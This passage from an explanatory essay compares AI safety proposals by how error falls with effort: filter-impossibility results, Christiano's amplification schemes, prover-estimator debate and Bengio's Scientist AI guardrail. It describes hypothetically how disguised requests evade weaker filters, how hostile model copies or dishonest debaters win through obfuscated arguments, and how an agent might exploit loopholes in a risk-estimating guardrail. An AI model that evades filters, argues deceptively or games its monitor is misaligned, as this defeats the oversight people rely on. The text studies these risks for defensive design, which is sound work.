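Bastounis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about translation into Lean. They argue that resolving every ambiguity in arbitrary mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether a program finishes, which no program can do in general. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but a programmer can still check three sentences about dates.

### Filters with less computation than the model

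In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models can't have an efficient filter that blocks harmful requests before the model reads them. An attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model can understand it but the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless one. Roughly, the request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve and the filter doesn't. They also describe a setting where filtering the model's output is intractable.

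The proof shows that such models exist, but not that every model in use is one of them, and it does not estimate how often real attacks get past real filters. It also does not rule out safeguards inside the model, or monitors with at least as much computation as the model they check. Barak's suggestion that a monitor may need more inference-time compute than the model is consistent with this result.

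## Which proposals would make error fall as effort grows?

None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for every useful system, so a general method could still make errors fall quickly as a developer adds computation. Researchers have proposed several candidates. Paul Christiano's amplification schemes combine many calls to one model, debate has two models argue before a weaker judge, and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI trains a model towards correct probabilities. For each, a developer would want to know how much computation it takes to add another nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example), and on which inputs.

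### Three copies and a vote

Christiano described his two schemes in October 2016. He started from the problem that dividing hard work among many copies of a model makes failure more likely, as a long chain of steps does. Reliability amplification is his method for bringing the failure rate back down.

He assumes that a copy behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε and is actively hostile with probability ε. Three copies discuss a task, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

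If ε is 1%, at least two of the three copies are bad about 0.03% of the time, in which case the scheme probably fails. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time. If the group chose at random in those cases, the bad proposal would win a third of the time and the failure rate would still be about 1%. The scheme therefore helps only if good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance.

Let *h* be the chance that a single bad proposal wins. For small ε,

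new failure rate ≈ 3*h*ε + 3ε²

The developer can repeat the scheme by treating each group of three as one member of a larger group. The table assumes that *h* is the same in every round and doesn't count the effort the discussions take.

| Rounds | Calls | Failure rate, *h* = 0 | Failure rate, *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 310 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
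| 8 | 6,561 | practically 0 | 1 in 1.4 million |

If good copies always spot the bad proposal, tripling the number of calls roughly squares the failure rate. This is similar to voting on a randomised algorithm, where doubling the number of runs has the same effect. But if good copies miss the bad proposal one time in ten, tripling the calls only cuts failures by a factor of about 3.3, so the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of calls. Christiano expected that recognition would usually be imperfect, and hoped that each round would still bring a large improvement.

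Some failures remain even when most copies are good. Suppose a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies can't agree on which answers are better, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. On a long task, the copies also need a shared plan. If the vote follows one copy's plan and that copy later fails, the others may be unable to continue. A hostile copy that is much more capable than the other two might also win the argument.

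The scheme also assumes that a good copy is good on every input. But all three copies may read the hotel's 03/04 as 4 March and approve one another's functions. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

### Making bad inputs harder to find

Security amplification measures safety by how hard an attacker must search for an input that causes failure. As a hypothetical example, if each round made that search ten times longer, six rounds would turn a search of 1,000 attempts into one of a billion. After each round, the developer trains a new model to imitate the slower combined system, so the next round can start from a single fast model.

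Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which no single copy of an agent reads the whole input. One copy might hold a single word and answer questions about it, while other copies use the answers to work out what the sentence means. He imagines an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker could no longer cause the failure just by sending the phrase, since no copy would see all of it. The attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase to one another, which is harder if the copies vary their wording at random.

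This wouldn't help if the trigger were a very common phrase, or if the weakness lay in a small judgment that the copies can't break down further. A false argument might also persuade the copies both when they follow its steps and when they review how they followed them. More rounds wouldn't stop that argument, so the difficulty of finding it would limit how secure the system could become. Training the new model can also introduce weaknesses.

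Christiano suggested that people could test meta-execution by playing the copies themselves, and his own trials had made him more optimistic. But he gave no measured attack rates and no proof that each round makes attacks harder. He later said that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible. A reader of his proposal has since objected that an organisation of well-behaved agents doesn't necessarily behave well.

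### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The debaters narrow the dispute so that the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the debate continues until the dispute depends only on which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can check that without reading the program.

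A dishonest debater can win a debate by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a model claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest model divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Barnes in which such "obfuscated arguments" arose naturally.

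In their protocol, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

- The prover says whether the estimator's current probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
- The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
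- The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains the difference between that probability and the outcome if it is right, and loses the difference if it is wrong. In earlier rounds, the outcome comes from random draws that use the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims, which penalises the estimator for giving inconsistent probabilities.

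For the false prime, the estimator can assign each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Its average gain can be positive only if it has more information than the estimator about where the factor is.

### What the debate theorem guarantees

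Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prover's error rate on questions from a stated source is below 4ε. If ε is 0.1%, for example, the bound is 0.4%. Training must have reached an equilibrium, where neither model can gain much by changing its strategy. The person must also judge the final claims correctly, and the prover must know the answer to every subclaim in a correct argument.

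The argument must also be stable, meaning that changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2. An argument that needs ten independent subclaims all to be true is not stable, since lowering each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 90%. If the conclusion needs only a majority of 11 independent subclaims to be true, the same change lowers its probability by less than one in a billion.

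Many sound arguments are delicate, so this condition may seem too strict. The researchers reply that it affects usefulness more than safety. Without stability, a correct argument may lose, but an honest estimator can still beat an incorrect one on average. They also suggest collecting more evidence to make arguments stable, but safety then depends on that evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs show how easily work that looks independent can share errors.

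The proof relates effort to error, but its bound on the estimator's computation rises steeply as the error rate falls. If the prover splits each claim into *q* subclaims, the bound includes a factor of 2^(2*q*), and *q* grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Halving the error rate therefore at least squares this factor. For an error rate below 1%, ε would have to be 0.25%. Ignoring constants, *q* would then be about 3,200 even if it grew only in proportion to 1/ε, and 2^(2*q*) would have more than 1,900 digits. This is only an upper bound, so a trained estimator might need far less computation. For a fixed ε, the computation grows much more slowly as the questions get larger, which was the researchers' aim.

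These results are theorems rather than tests of trained models. The researchers cite earlier debates between language models, judged by other language models, that showed some positive signs. With their protocol, a developer can also tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked, because the payoff falls below a known threshold if the models can't find arguments that meet the conditions.

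### A predictor that approaches the right probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. It would average the predictions of many theories that could explain its data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. These weights form the Bayesian posterior. For the hotel's date, 03/04, the system might give 4 March a probability of 70% and 3 April 30%. A guardrail, which checks actions before they happen, could then stop the booking until somebody asks the hotel.

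The training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. The system generates its own training examples from its theories, so a larger network and longer training should bring its answers closer to that solution without new real-world data. Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that convergence requires unlimited computation but not unlimited data.

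A predictor with correct probabilities can still give wrong answers. If it gives the two dates 70% and 30% and has to choose one, choosing the likelier date will be wrong 30% of the time. Asking the hotel can remove that error, which no amount of computation can do.

The rate of convergence is also unknown. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the predictor approaches the posterior on the queries it receives in use. The paper doesn't state how much computation is needed to reach a given error rate, and even when there is a single best solution, training isn't guaranteed to find it.

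### Theories the network misses, and attacks on it

With limited computation, the network may give a theory a slightly wrong weight, include a bad theory or miss a good one. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio considers missing theories the most serious danger. A developer can allow for slightly wrong weights with a safety margin, and extra bad theories mostly make the system too cautious. But if the network misses a plausible theory that predicts harm, it may confidently approve a dangerous action. Drawing more samples won't reveal the missing theory, because the network almost never produces it.

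Bengio proposes searching more widely and giving the network every theory that people have written down. It could then miss only theories that people had missed too. This should reduce the danger, but it gives no probability of failure.

Bengio also worries that an agent could learn to exploit loopholes in the network that estimates its risks. Like any other network, it can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could reject suspicious queries or use extra computation to correct its estimate during an attack.

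In 2026, Bengio and colleagues excluded adversarial queries from their guarantees. They still expect the design to help against prompt injection, because the system would record an instruction in a supplier's email as something the supplier wrote, not as a command. An attacker might instead corrupt the training data or the program that labels it.

### LawZero's 2026 safety theorem

LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI, announced the 2026 paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The main theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated wrong predictions, such as a chatbot slowly damaging many users' mental health while a guardrail approves each reply. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of such a harm above a chosen limit. The theorem states that

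probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In the paper's example, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

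The researchers call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. A predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so the true share could be far larger. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. They acknowledge that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. A red team could show that *R* is large, but finding few dangerous predictors wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

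The bound doesn't include the amount of computation, so it can't show how much safer a system becomes with more effort. It also leaves out unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes, such as misreading a date.

The experimental evidence is still limited. Bengio describes simulations from 2024 that agreed with an earlier theory, but only in toy settings where exact calculation was possible. LawZero's *Research* also describes an experiment in which existing language models could often detect changes to their internal activity. That experiment doesn't test whether a Scientist AI predictor converges.

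### Effort, error and inputs compared

| Proposal | How failure changes with effort | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability amplification | Falls very fast if copies always recognise a bad proposal, but as a power law if they miss a fixed share | Inputs on which a good copy behaves well |
| Security amplification | An attacker's search should grow each round, by an unknown factor | Inputs chosen by an attacker, without a proof |
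| Prover-estimator debate | Error stays below 4ε, but the bound on computation grows at least exponentially in 1/ε | The average over a stated source |
| Scientist AI | Predictions should approach the correct probabilities, at an unknown rate | The average over queries in use |

The proposals would also handle the hotel's 03/04 differently. Reliability amplification would probably repeat the misreading. A debate could narrow to what 03/04 means, and a hotel employee acting as judge could settle it. Scientist AI could report that both readings are plausible, so that somebody asks which one is correct.
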